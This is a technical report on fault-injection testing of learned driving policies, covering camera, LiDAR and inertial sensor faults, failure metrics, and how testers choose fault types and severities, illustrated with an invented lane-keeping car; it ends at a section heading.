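# Testing a learned driving policy with injected sensor faults

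## What a sensor-fault test of a driving policy measures

A learned driving policy is a trained model that maps sensor data to driving commands or to a planned path. A sensor-fault test checks how the policy drives when those data are faulty. The tester corrupts the data, for example by blurring or freezing the camera image, lets the policy drive a route, usually in a simulator, and records whether the car reaches the end, leaves its lane, hits something or stops. Engineers call this method fault injection, and they used it on fault-tolerant computers long before anyone applied it to cars. The test produces failure counts, and much of the difficulty is in working out what they measure.

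### The policy and its loop

Driving software traditionally consists of separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an end-to-end system as one in which training optimises the whole mapping from inputs to driving for the final driving task. The inputs may be camera images, laser or radar scans, the car's own speed and a route command such as "turn left". The outputs may be steering and throttle, or a short path that a separate controller turns into steering. The idea is older than modern deep learning. The paper traces it from ALVINN, an early neural network that mapped road images to steering, to PilotNet, a network trained on human driving that controlled a car on real roads.

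The simplest way to train such a policy is behaviour cloning. A person drives, a computer records each image and the person's action, and training adjusts the network until its output matches that action. Developers can then check the network on recordings kept out of training. This is an open-loop test, because the recording shows what happened when the person drove, and the policy's outputs can't change later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the policy's commands move the vehicle and so change what the sensors record next.

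This report uses an invented example to illustrate the difference and to work through calculations. In the example, a car keeps its lane using one forward camera and a policy trained by behaviour cloning. The numbers are chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Invented running example | Value | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and policy rate | 20 frames per second | one command every 0.05 s |
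| Speed with a healthy camera | 8 m/s | 0.4 m of road per frame |
| Routes | ten roads of 200 m | 25 s and 500 frames per road |
| Lane and car width | 4 m and 1.8 m | 1.1 m free on each side of a centred car |
| Time limit | 60 s per road | an average below about 3.3 m/s is too slow |

If the policy misreads one frame and the car points 2 degrees away from the lane direction until the next frame, the car moves about 1.4 cm sideways, which is too little to notice. If the heading error persists uncorrected, the cross-track error (the car's sideways distance from a reference line, here the lane centre) grows at 0.28 m/s, and the car reaches the lane line in just under four seconds. An open-loop test would record the same 2-degree mistake on each frame but could not show the cross-track error growing.

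A policy's own actions can lead to worse failures than drift. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury et al., 2021) describes a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. In the human recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so a policy that receives its own previous action as an input can score well by repeating it. On the road, if the policy brakes once by mistake, that action becomes the input to its next decision, and the car keeps braking. Tests on held-out recordings miss this failure because the previous action in them was always the human's.

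The same paper restates a bound on how far errors can compound. Let ε be the chance that the policy picks a different action from the human at one step, and T the number of steps. If errors did not affect later steps, a drive would contain about Tε of them. When each error can push the car into situations that the recordings rarely cover, where the policy errs more often, the worst-case total grows as T²ε. For the invented car, T is 500. If ε is one in a thousand, Tε is half an error and T²ε is 250 errors. Real policies may stay far below this bound. Spencer and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning did very well on the benchmarks then in use, which they considered too simple to capture the problem.

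A sensor fault raises ε for as long as it lasts, and it can also leave the car out of position. If a camera freezes for three seconds and then works again, its image is correct but may show the road from half a metre too far left and at an angle that the human driver never took. Whether the car gets back to the centre then depends on the training data. Guan and colleagues point to ChauffeurNet, a policy whose developers added synthetic perturbations to the training data to teach it to recover. A closed-loop fault test therefore measures both how well the policy copes with bad input and how well it recovers from the consequences, and a failure count alone does not separate the two.

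Open-loop tests are useful because they take few resources to run and are repeatable. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats their scores as auxiliary evidence because they cannot measure accumulating errors or recovery. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites a partial exception from Waymo, the driverless-car company. Within one family of models, open-loop loss and closed-loop failure rates followed a regular relationship as data and computing power grew, but the relationship did not hold between families. Corrupting recorded images may therefore be a reasonable way to screen faults before a test campaign, but it cannot establish whether the car stays on the road.

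### From a bad image to a car over the line

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. In the invented car, a smear on the lens is the fault, a wrong estimate of the lane position and the steering angle computed from it are errors, and crossing the lane line is the failure.

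A fault does not always lead to an error, or an error to a failure. A smear over the sky in a camera image may change nothing that the policy uses, in which case the fault is dormant. A wrong steering angle that lasts one frame moves the car a centimetre or two off course, and the policy corrects this on the next good frame. Avižienis and colleagues note that many errors never reach the outside of the system.

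Whether a frozen image is a failure or a fault depends on where one draws the system's boundary. It is a failure for the camera's manufacturer but an external fault for the policy. On the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues, an external fault does harm only where the system has a vulnerability that lets it in. The test examines that vulnerability in the policy.

Here, a sensor fault is a difference between a sensor's output and what a healthy sensor would have delivered at the same moment. A healthy camera in fog delivers a foggy picture, so fog is not a fault by this definition. The driving literature uses the word more loosely, and published fault campaigns often include fog. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) starts from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which defines a fault as an abnormal condition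 that can cause an element to fail. The paper then extends the word to rain, fog and other outside conditions that spoil the sensor's output, and says that this is common practice.

A fault can also appear harmless because something other than the policy is steering. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the default controller in Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark, often replaced a model's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. With the replacement switched off, UniAD's driving score on ten routes fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed (52.37 to 52.49). Under the default controller, a baseline that ignored every sensor, held a constant speed and steered towards the route point scored 48.57.

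The experiment involved no injected faults, but it raises a problem for fault testing. No camera fault would affect that baseline's driving, so a careless tester would record it as perfectly robust. A fault campaign needs clean runs, with no fault injected, for comparison (the fault-injection literature calls them golden runs). Yet a small gap between clean and faulty runs is evidence of robustness only if the policy was using the camera to steer.

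### AVFI, an early statement of the method

*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes most elements of a modern fault-injection campaign in two pages. Its Autonomous Vehicle Fault Injector works with CARLA, an open simulator of towns with traffic, pedestrians and weather. The driving agent is a neural network trained by imitation that receives images from one forward-facing colour camera on the hood. In CARLA, a server simulates the world and a separate client program drives the car. The injector intercepts each image on its way from server to client, alters it and passes it to the network. The network's command returns to the server, which moves the car and renders the next image, so the simulation remains closed-loop during the fault.

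The tool covers four classes of fault:

- Data faults alter measurements such as camera images, laser scans or satellite positions.
- Hardware faults flip bits, or hold them at one value, in processors, sensors or communication networks.
- Timing faults delay, drop or reorder data on its way between components.
- Machine-learning faults add noise to the network's own parameters.

A data, hardware or timing fault is a sensor fault if it changes what the sensor delivers, such as a stuck bit inside the camera or a delayed image. Faults in the processor or in the neural network's parameters also matter when testing a whole vehicle, but injecting them tests for different vulnerabilities.

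Jha and colleagues also proposed four measures. Mission success rate is the percentage of drives in which the agent completes its route within a fixed time. Traffic violations per kilometre counts lane violations, driving on the kerb and collisions. Accidents per kilometre counts only collisions. Time to traffic violation is the time between the injection of the fault and the resulting violation. A longer time is better because it gives the system more chance to detect the problem and correct itself.

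Each measure records something that another misses. A car that never moves commits no violations but completes no missions, so it scores well on safety and badly on completion. Violations per kilometre also depend on how far the car drives, and a fault or the tester's stopping rule can shorten the drive. If a hypothetical car crosses the line once after 20 m and the tester ends the run there, it scores 50 violations per kilometre. If the tester lets it continue to 200 m with no further violations, it scores 5.

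Time to violation is defined only for drives that contain a violation. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes the same problem in tests of computers. If nothing has happened when observation ends, the event might have come later or never. An average time to violation is therefore hard to interpret without the number of drives that had no violation.

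The AVFI results are preliminary, as Jha and colleagues say, and appear only as plots. The plots compare drives without injection with drives under five camera faults: Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels), a solid occlusion, a transparent occlusion and water drops. Under the faults, success rates fell overall and varied more, and violations per kilometre rose. Violations also rose significantly in a separate series that delayed the network's commands by up to 30 frames, which is 2 seconds at the simulator's 15 frames per second. A car at 8 m/s covers 16 m in that time, so the rise is hardly surprising, though Jha and colleagues call the delay "a mere 2 s". The paper is useful for its method but not as a source of failure rates, because it gives neither the number of drives nor the strength of each camera fault.

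*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) also injected faults into the radar, camera and car-sensor data of openpilot, a driver-assistance system used on real roads. It compared injecting faults at random with injecting them at moments chosen through a hazard analysis. The method is still in use. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a hardware-in-the-loop test rig that delays sensor data and shifts the assumed position of the sensors.

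### Finding failures, comparing policies, estimating a rate

Whether to inject faults at random or at chosen moments depends on what the tester wants to learn. A developer who wants to find failures should inject faults where failures are likely. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call this task falsification, which means finding one disturbance that makes the system violate a stated safety property. The search may use any method, since a single failing drive that developers can replay and repair justifies the effort. However, its failure counts are a poor guide to how often the car fails. If a search on the invented car runs 200 drives and 60 of them fail, the failure rate is not 30 per cent, because the search kept returning to settings where the car did badly. All 60 failures may even come from the same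 weakness, since falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out.

Such counts also do not show which of two policies is better. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* that a search algorithm may suit one system and not another, so the numbers of failures found are not directly comparable unless the search has also reached some agreed coverage. A fair comparison gives both policies the same roads, faults, fault strengths and random seeds (the numbers that start a simulator's random processes). *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) comes close to this design. It replays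 each CARLA route with the camera, the laser scanner or both corrupted, averages three runs with seeds from a fixed pool, and compares the same family of network with and without a new component.

A comparison of policies need not inject faults in the proportions found on the road, but the mix can determine which policy scores better. In an invented example, policy A fails 20 per cent of drives under blur and 80 per cent under a frozen image, while policy B fails 50 and 40 per cent. With equal numbers of each fault, A fails 50 per cent of its drives and B 45 per cent, so B looks slightly better. If nine faults in ten are blur, A fails 26 per cent and B 49 per cent, so A looks better. A comparison should therefore report results for each fault separately, or at least state the weight given to each.

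Estimating a failure rate is the most demanding use of a sensor-fault test because the sample must represent a larger population. Arlat and colleagues recommend statistically sampling both the faults and the operating conditions from those expected in operation, to keep bias small. Hand-picked difficult cases are ideal for finding failures, but they bias the estimate unless the analysis corrects for how the tester picked them. The test also needs enough trials to make the estimate precise enough to report.

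### The conditional failure rate

A trial is one drive of one route under one fault setting with one random seed. The quantity that most fault tests estimate is the conditional failure rate, the probability of failure given that a particular fault is present, over a stated set of routes:

P(failure | fault, severity, routes)

Severity is the strength of the injected fault, measured on a physical scale, such as the width of a blur, or in numbered levels. If n trials under one setting, spread over the routes as planned, produce k failures, the estimated failure rate is k/n. Some trials may give a different result when the tester repeats them with identical settings, including the seed. Software engineers call such a test flaky, and a single run of it is a poor basis for counting failures.

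The tester sets up everything to the right of the bar, including the fault, so the rate doesn't measure how often the fault happens in service. Arlat and colleagues likewise write of computers that fault-injection experiments yield conditional probabilities, which must be combined with rates of fault occurrence to give an overall measure of dependability. Say the invented car fails 30 per cent of drives with a frozen image, and the image freezes in one drive out of 10,000. Frozen images then account for 3 failures in 100,000 drives, if the tested freezes resemble the real ones. If the image froze a hundred times as often, the conditional rate would still be 30 per cent, but frozen images would account for 300 failures in 100,000 drives.

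The routes belong in the formula because the harm a fault does depends on the road. Suppose the frozen image makes the invented car fail on all three roads with bends and on none of the seven straight ones. The failure rate is 30 per cent over these ten roads, but it would be zero over ten straight roads and might approach 100 per cent over ten roads with bends. Each rate could be the correct answer to a different question. A tester who picks the roads after seeing the results can therefore also pick the rate, even without intending to cheat, because it is easy to find a reason why a road that produced a failure was unrepresentative.

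The tester is equally free to choose the pass rule, which also affects the failure rate. Imagine ten trials whose largest cross-track errors are 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.7 m. If a boundary exit (leaving the lane or track by more than a stated amount) begins where the side of the car crosses the line, at 1.1 m for a car pointing along the lane, four trials fail. If the rule allows another 40 cm, only one fails, although the driving is the same. The tester must also decide how to score a safe stop, a controlled halt in an acceptable place after the system can no longer drive safely, which standards call a minimal risk condition. Whether it counts as a pass or a failure to finish determines whether the test rewards or penalises caution. Corso and colleagues make defining the safety property the first step of validation, before choosing any algorithm. For a fault test,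 that means writing down the routes, the time limit and the pass rule before the first run, and applying the same rule to the clean runs. If the invented car already leaves its lane on one road in ten with a healthy camera, the fault does not account for all of a four-in-ten rate measured with the fault present.

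## Choosing which sensor faults to inject

A conditional failure rate applies to one particular fault, so the tester has to choose the faults before measuring anything. The quickest source is an image-processing library, which can blur, darken or recolour a picture in a line of code, but the resulting list depends on what programmers found easy to write. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, more carefully built a catalogue from the literature. Their search returned 2,943 papers, which they ranked and worked through until ten in a row added nothing new. The resulting 38 perturbations are a good record of what researchers have done to driving images. They include black zigzag lines drawn across the picture, but no frozen or delayed images.

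Alternatively, the tester can start from the hardware by listing the sensor's parts, identifying how each can fail, and working out what each failure does to the data.

### Taking the camera apart

Failure mode and effects analysis is a standard procedure in reliability engineering. Engineers list the ways a component can fail, identify the causes and effects of each, rank the failures by risk (probability combined with severity) and deal with the worst. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) divided a car's front camera into five parts and applied this procedure to it.

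| Part | Function | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | focuses light | loss of focus, wrong brightness, scratches, dirt, condensation, ice, raindrops, flare |
| Body | holds and protects the electronics | water, salt corrosion, heat, electrical overload |
| Bayer filter | lets each light-sensitive cell record only red, green or blue | loss of colour |
| Image sensor | turns light into electric charge and then into numbers | dead pixels, banding, dust spots, bright lines from laser damage |
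| Image signal processor | turns the raw numbers into a finished picture | no response, or a missing step such as noise reduction, sharpening or colour reconstruction |

The analysis lists 26 failures, each of which either alters the image or prevents it from arriving. Several produce similar images. A broken vibration-reduction mechanism blurs the image much as a badly focused lens does, and dust on the image sensor resembles dirt on the lens. One injected effect can therefore represent several causes, but the tester still needs to know the causes to judge how likely the effect is.

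Ceccarelli and Secci could not complete the ranking because they found no reference data to support credible risk ratings. Their list shows what can go wrong with a camera but not how often. They instead measured the effects of the failures, using 130 settings of a software library that imitates them. Thirty-six of these settings are pictures of dirt, 25 are levels of blur and only one represents failed colour reconstruction. An average over all 130 would weight each failure by its number of settings, so dirt would get more than a quarter of the weight.

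The detector study scored six object detectors from 0 to 100 on how well they found cars in the altered images. With clean images, the detectors scored between 86 and 90 for ordinary two-dimensional boxes. Under a fairly strong blur, none scored above 60, while 500 black pixels lowered the worst-affected detector's score by only four points. These open-loop results are useful for screening faults, but finding a car in a photograph is a different task from staying in lane. The study also left out every failure that delivers no image, and a driving test must include those failures.

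### Noise, and one pixel worked through

In the formulas below, I is the value a healthy camera would give a pixel, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and J is the pixel's value after the fault is injected.

Gaussian noise adds a random number to each pixel:

J = I + n, with n drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The injector draws a new random value n for every pixel in every frame and clips the results to the range 0 to 255. This simulates noise from the electronics that read and amplify the signal, which occurs in both dark and bright scenes.

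Poisson noise comes from light itself. Photons arrive separately and at random, so two equal exposures of the same surface give slightly different counts. If g is the number of photons the sensor records per grey level, the injector draws a count N and converts it back:

J = N / g, with N drawn from a Poisson distribution of mean g × I

The standard deviation of J is the square root of I / g, so it grows with brightness. As an example, we compare a dark pixel with value 25 and a bright one with value 225, using σ = 10 and g = 1. To make the comparison fair, we assume each random draw is 1.2 standard deviations above its mean.

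| Invented pixel | Gaussian: spread | Gaussian: new value | Poisson: spread | Poisson: new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, 25 | 10 (40% of the value) | 37 | 5 (20%) | 31 |
| Bright, 225 | 10 (4%) | 237 | 15 (7%) | 243 |

Gaussian noise disturbs dark and bright pixels by the same amount, which matters far more in the dark ones. Poisson noise disturbs bright pixels by more grey levels, but by a smaller share of their value. A real sensor has both kinds of noise, and their variances add. At dusk, when the painted line may be only 20 or 30 grey levels brighter than the asphalt, Gaussian noise with a σ chosen on daylight pictures may be much harsher for a lane-keeping policy than anything the camera would produce.

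Salt-and-pepper noise turns each pixel pure black or pure white with a small probability. Bit errors in the converter or the data link can cause it. The affected pixels lose their original values but the rest are unchanged, so a simple filter that compares neighbouring pixels removes most of the noise.

All three formulas suit raw sensor values better than finished images. The image signal processor brightens dark areas, fills in colours from neighbouring cells and smooths the result, which turns independent specks into soft blotches. Ceccarelli and Secci add Gaussian noise to the finished image to imitate a processor that has skipped noise reduction. Their σ runs from 0.2 to 5, and they call 5 an excessive disturbance. A σ of 5 would add only faint grain on a scale of 0 to 255 but would hide the picture on a scale of 0 to 1, so any value of σ should be reported with its scale.

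Setting two kinds of noise to the same "level" doesn't make them comparable either. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested a lane-keeping network called DAVE-2 on ten roads at five levels of each perturbation. In the Udacity simulator, the network failed 7 of 50 drives under Gaussian noise and none under Poisson noise. The researchers had set the levels by eye, raising each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, so the result doesn't establish that Poisson noise of the same physical strength is safer.

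### Blur, brightness, defects and dirt

Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. The simplest version takes the plain mean over a square of k by k pixels, a Gaussian blur gives nearer neighbours more weight, and motion blur averages along a line. Causes include an out-of-focus lens and a camera that shakes during the exposure. Ceccarelli and Secci use the plain mean with k from 1 to 25. They describe k = 1 as a very light blur, but the mean of one pixel is the pixel itself, so that setting leaves the image unchanged. The formula's weakness is that it blurs the whole picture equally, whereas a badly focused lens may blur the bonnet and the distant road by different amounts, and motion blur is stronger where the image moves faster.

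A brightness fault multiplies every pixel by a factor b and caps the result at 255. A stuck shutter, a stuck iris or faulty exposure control can cause it. Darkening a finished picture this way leaves too little noise. The bright pixel in the table has a value of 225 and a Poisson spread of 15. Multiplying the picture by one ninth reduces the value to 25 and the spread to 1.7. If the sensor had really received one ninth of the light, the value would also be 25, but the spread would be 5. Simulating a loss of light realistically therefore requires adding noise as well as lowering b. Brightening has a different limitation, because it makes different pixels indistinguishable once they reach 255.

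To simulate dead pixels, the injector sets chosen pixels to black. It must use the same positions in every frame because a dead pixel stays dead. If it picks new positions for each frame, it produces the "pepper" half of salt-and-pepper noise, a different fault with a different cause. Tests on single photographs cannot reveal this mistake, but it may matter to a policy that compares successive frames. Banding darkens regular rows or columns, usually because the circuits that read them out behave unevenly.

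To imitate dirt, ice or water on the lens, the injector blends in a second picture D:

J = (1 − α) × I + α × D

α is the opacity at that pixel, from 0 for clear glass to 1 for a spot that hides everything. The choice of D can matter more than the type of fault. One detector's score ranged from 21 to 87 across the five rain pictures that Ceccarelli and Secci used, compared with 88 on clean images. A real raindrop bends light, so it shows a small distorted copy of the scene instead of the overlay's patch, and it runs down the glass as the car drives. A fixed overlay therefore suits dried mud better than rain.

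### Missing, frozen, delayed and reordered frames

A camera can also deliver good images at the wrong time. Here, I(t) is the healthy image at frame t, and J(t) is what the policy receives.

- In a frozen stream, J(t) = I(s) for every frame from s onwards.
- In a delayed stream, J(t) = I(t − d), where d is the delay in frames.
- In a reordered stream, the policy might receive frames 5, 7, 6 and 8.
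- In a missing frame, there is no J(t).

Freezes and similar faults mostly start in the image processor, the cable or the computer, when a program stalls, a buffer fills up or a connection comes loose. Ceccarelli and Secci mention a freeze only briefly, as a possible result of a failure in correcting lens distortion. The analysis should cover the whole path from the camera to the policy, because one that stops at the camera's housing will miss most of these faults.

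In the invented car, a delay of five frames means that the policy receives images from a quarter of a second ago, when the car was 2 m further back. This hardly matters on a straight road, but in a bend the policy keeps correcting for a position that the car has already left. A monitor that checks images one at a time for blur or darkness can't detect the delay, because each image is flawless. Comparing neighbouring frames reveals a freeze, because sensor noise makes two live images differ slightly even when the car is standing still. This comparison can't reveal a constant delay, so the monitor also needs reliable time stamps.

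A missing frame is harder to specify than it looks because its effect depends on the software around the policy. That software may wait, reuse the previous image, pass on a black one or start braking. A test record that contains only "camera lost" doesn't show which of these happened.

### Laser, satellite and inertial sensors

A LiDAR uses lasers to measure the distance to surrounding surfaces and outputs a cloud of points. The injector can imitate its three characteristic faults. Water droplets and dirt on the window can cause lost points, which the injector imitates by deleting each point with some probability. A failed laser or detector removes a beam, so the injector deletes every point from selected lasers. Spray or interference can produce false returns, which the injector imitates by adding points where there is nothing. Deleting points at random is the mildest of these faults because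 it thins the cloud throughout, whereas mud on the window removes a whole sector, which may contain a pedestrian.

A satellite receiver can lose its signal, or report a position that jumps when signals bounce off buildings. An inertial unit contains accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes, which measure how fast the car is turning. A simple model of a faulty gyroscope is:

measured turning rate = true rate + bias + random noise

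A sensor bias, which may drift slowly, is more dangerous than random noise of the same size. Suppose a gyroscope reports 20 times a second for four seconds. A constant error of 0.5 degrees per second adds up to a heading error of 2 degrees. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees per second mostly cancel, and the typical heading error is about 0.2 degrees. Injecting only random noise would therefore understate this sensor's heading error roughly tenfold.

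Matos, Durães and Cunha (2025), in *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation*, tested these sensors in a closed loop. They connected CARLA to Autoware, an open-source driving system made of separate modules, and altered the sensor messages passing between the two. Their results can help in choosing faults, but they don't show how a camera-driven network would cope, because Autoware is not a single learned policy and its camera was not working in the version they used.

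Its design is simple enough to copy. It combines five sensor outputs, two types of fault and five starting places for the fault, which makes 50 runs. In each run, the fault begins at one of five places along the same urban route (the start, a stop sign, a right turn, a pedestrian crossing or a junction without signals) and lasts until the end. Before these runs, Matos and colleagues made 25 golden runs with ordinary sensor noise, and Autoware completed all of them. The noise strengths below follow *Simulating the effects of sensor failures on autonomous vehicles* (Matos, 2025), the master's report behind the article.

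| Sensor output | Severe noise | Result when silent | Result under severe noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | each point off by 2–10% of its distance | 5 collisions | 5 timeouts |
| Satellite position | about ±20 m | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Gyroscope | 5–50% of the turning rate | 5 completed | 3 collisions, 1 lane or route exit, 1 timeout |
| Accelerometer | 5–50% of the acceleration | 5 completed | 5 completed |
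| Orientation | 0.2 radians, or 11.5 degrees | 5 completed | 5 completed |

The two troublesome sensors, the LiDAR and the gyroscope, responded to faults in opposite ways. When the LiDAR went silent, the van drove on until it hit something, whereas severe noise made it stop. A silent gyroscope did no harm, but a noisy one made the van swerve. Matos and colleagues repeated the noisy gyroscope runs five times at each starting place, and the van completed none of the 25 repeats. The article lists 14 collisions among these repeats, and the master's report lists 15. Injecting only the total loss of each sensor, on the assumption that it is the worst fault, would have missed the gyroscope problem.

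Autoware finds its position by matching LiDAR scans against a stored map and combining the result with the other sensors in a filter that skips missing readings but uses wrong ones. On this route, map matching mostly determined the position estimate, so satellite errors made no difference. Matos and colleagues warn that the same errors could matter on an open highway, where a scan has fewer features to match.

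Some details weaken the comparison between sensors. The gyroscope noise is a percentage of the turning rate, so it is close to zero on a straight road. In a quarter turn lasting five seconds, it can reach 9 degrees per second, which is 180 times the largest error the article gives for commercial gyroscopes. A shift of 0.0002 degrees of latitude is about 22 m on the ground, which agrees with the master's report, but the article gives about 10 m.

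"Silent" is ambiguous too. Matos describes replacing the data with empty or constant values, such as zeros, and elsewhere describes the message rate dropping to zero. These faults differ because a gyroscope reading of zero indicates to the filter that the car isn't turning, while a missing message carries no information. The injector's description also mentions silence only for the inertial unit as a whole. If the campaign worked that way, its 15 silent inertial runs all tested the same fault, even though they were labeled as three different ones.

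A reviewer of the article asked why it included no offsets, drifts or stuck values, and why a single Gaussian represented every kind of error. Matos and colleagues replied that silence and severe noise were representative extremes, and they listed the other faults as future work. That is a fair reason for a first demonstration of a tool. But a gyroscope stuck at a plausible value produces steady, believable data that is wrong, which is not an intermediate case between silence and noise, and the campaign did not test any fault like it.

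### Faults, weather and artificial edits

The same reviewer distinguished between testing to find software flaws by any means and testing to learn how the car behaves under faults that can occur in a real vehicle. A perturbation with no physical cause can be useful only for finding flaws.

The zigzag overlay does not correspond to any real camera fault. When Lambertenghi and colleagues tested it, DAVE-2 completed all 50 drives in each of two simulators, although its steering became much less steady in Udacity. They conclude that all the image perturbations expose failures, but their driving results include none for the zigzag overlay.

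False colour, which swaps, inverts or averages the colour channels, made DAVE-2 fail 38 of 50 drives in the Udacity simulator. Greyscale, which is closer to what a camera with a failed Bayer filter would deliver, made it fail 17. False colour is more useful for finding weaknesses, because the many failures suggest that the network relies heavily on colour. Greyscale is the better choice for estimating risk, because calculating accidents per year requires multiplying the failure rate by how often the fault occurs, and there is no such frequency for false colour.

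Lambertenghi and colleagues discarded some edits, such as turning the picture upside down, because the image no longer showed a valid driving scene with its meaning intact. That is a sensible condition for expecting the car to drive, but it does not test whether a camera could produce the image. An edit that looks artificial may still have an ordinary cause. Shifting the whole picture sideways, which their catalogue lists as a geometric transformation, made DAVE-2 fail 40 of 50 drives in Udacity. A camera knocked slightly out of line on its mount would shift the picture in much the same way.

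Weather is not a sensor fault as defined earlier, so it belongs in a separate group. A test in fog measures whether the car can drive in conditions its designers may not have promised to handle. A raindrop on the lens is a fault, unlike rain in the air, because a clean lens would have produced a different image. Ceccarelli and Secci count flare as a failure, but they also attribute it to the structure of the lens and say it is still hard to remove in modern designs. Flare is an operating condition if every healthy camera of a given model flares in low sun.

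The distinction affects how one builds the test. Adding white specks to a camera image changes only the image, whereas snow also affects tyre grip, the other sensors and how other drivers behave. If a car has both a camera and a LiDAR, a fog filter on the camera still leaves the LiDAR with clear-weather data. The result can then look better than it would in real fog, which would degrade the LiDAR data too.

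### A selection rule, applied to the invented car

Testers can choose faults by their plausibility, their expected harm and how well they cover distinct mechanisms. A fault is plausible if the tester can name a part of the vehicle under test and a cause that would produce the fault. If there are no failure statistics, labelling faults "common", "possible" or "rare" is better than inventing probabilities. A rare fault should stay on the list if it could cause a crash.

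A fault's expected harm depends on whether it affects information the policy needs and whether any system in the car would detect it. An entirely black image is easy to detect, as Ceccarelli and Secci point out, but a frozen image may pass as healthy. The estimate of harm is a guess before the test, and the gyroscope result shows that a reasonable guess can be very wrong. A low estimate should therefore never be the only reason for leaving out a fault that is common on the road.

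Choosing for coverage keeps variants of the same fault from filling the list. Five kinds of blur may all rank high on harm but reveal the same weakness. The tester therefore groups the candidate faults by how they change the information the policy receives, picks the most plausible and harmful fault from each group, and adds another only if it works differently.

The entries below are judgements about the invented car, not measurements.

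| Candidate in the invented example | Possible cause | Expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low light with matching noise | exposure control fails | high at dusk | keep |
| Gaussian noise alone | readout electronics | moderate | leave out, since the low-light fault includes noise |
| Loss of focus | heat or vibration moves the lens | moderate | keep |
| A few dead pixels | ageing sensor | low | screen on recorded images first |
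| Dirt over the lane line | spray from the road | high | keep |
| Image shifted sideways | knocked camera mount | high | keep |
| Frozen image | stalled processor | high in bends | keep |
| Delayed image | overloaded computer | high in bends | keep |
| No image | broken cable | high, but easy to detect | keep |
| Fog | none, as the camera is healthy | not a fault | move to a weather test |
| Zigzag lines | none | not a fault | use only to look for weaknesses |

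Frozen and delayed images are both timing faults, but both stay in the test because they affect the policy differently. During a freeze, the policy cannot see the effect of its steering, while with a delay it sees the effect late and may steer too far. Dead pixels are common enough to check, and doing so on recorded images takes little effort. If the policy's steering output barely changes, the tester can leave dead pixels out of the driving test and record why.

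Removing the camera image entirely also tests for the problem found in Bench2Drive, where a controller often replaced the model's steering. Without the image, the policy cannot detect bends in the road, so it should fail on the three roads with bends unless something else stops the car. If it drives them as well as before, another component is steering. The straight roads cannot be used for this test, because a car that keeps going may reach the end. Some of Ceccarelli and Secci's simulated drives succeeded this way, with an entirely black image on a straight road.

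Seven faults remain. Testing each fault once on each of the ten roads, with a single strength and start time per fault, takes 70 trials, or about 29 minutes of simulated driving if every car reaches the end.

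## Setting the severity, onset and duration of a fault

Each of the seven faults kept for the invented car still needs a severity, a start time and a duration. Loss of focus can soften a lane line slightly or blur it into a grey smear, and an image can freeze for one frame or for the rest of the drive. A tester can set severity in physical units, from measurements of real sensors, or by the point at which people can no longer read the image. Start time and duration matter as much as severity, because a freeze that has no effect on a straight road can send the car over the lane line in a bend.

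### Three scales for severity

A fault's severity can be set in physical units, such as the standard deviation of the noise, the percentage of pixels lost or the seconds of delay. The *FaultGene* test rig uses physical units for its timing and mounting faults. Another laboratory can reproduce a delay of 0.2 seconds exactly, and an engineer can compare it with the camera's specification. At high values, though, the unit may stop describing the fault. When a delay exceeds the perception model's tolerance for late data, the rig treats the frame as dropped, so the fault becomes a loss of data rather than a delay.

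A fault's physical value is also a poor guide to the harm it does. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay et al., 2022) notes that brightening an image makes objects harder to see if the image is already bright, but easier to see if it is dark.

The tester can fit the severity scale to a particular vehicle by measuring its sensors. They could film a grey card in different light to find the camera's noise, or log when each frame arrives over a few weeks of driving. Suppose that in the invented car's log, 999 frames in 1,000 arrive within 0.08 seconds and the latest takes 0.6 seconds. Those two delays would be sensible severity levels, "unusual" and "worst seen". Such measurements would have exposed the unrealistically strong gyroscope noise in the Autoware campaign. But logs from healthy cars contain few of the faults that matter most, so measuring a cracked lens or a failing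 cable requires finding a damaged part or damaging one deliberately.

The third scale uses human judgement. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) presents a software library for altering driving images. Three assessors independently raised the strength of each effect until a person could no longer tell from the image what the car should do, and their agreement fixed the threshold. The researchers set the maximum strength just below that threshold and divided the range into five equal steps. The tester therefore has a reason to expect the policy to cope, since a person could still choose a driving action from the same image.

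### Why level 3 of two faults is not the same

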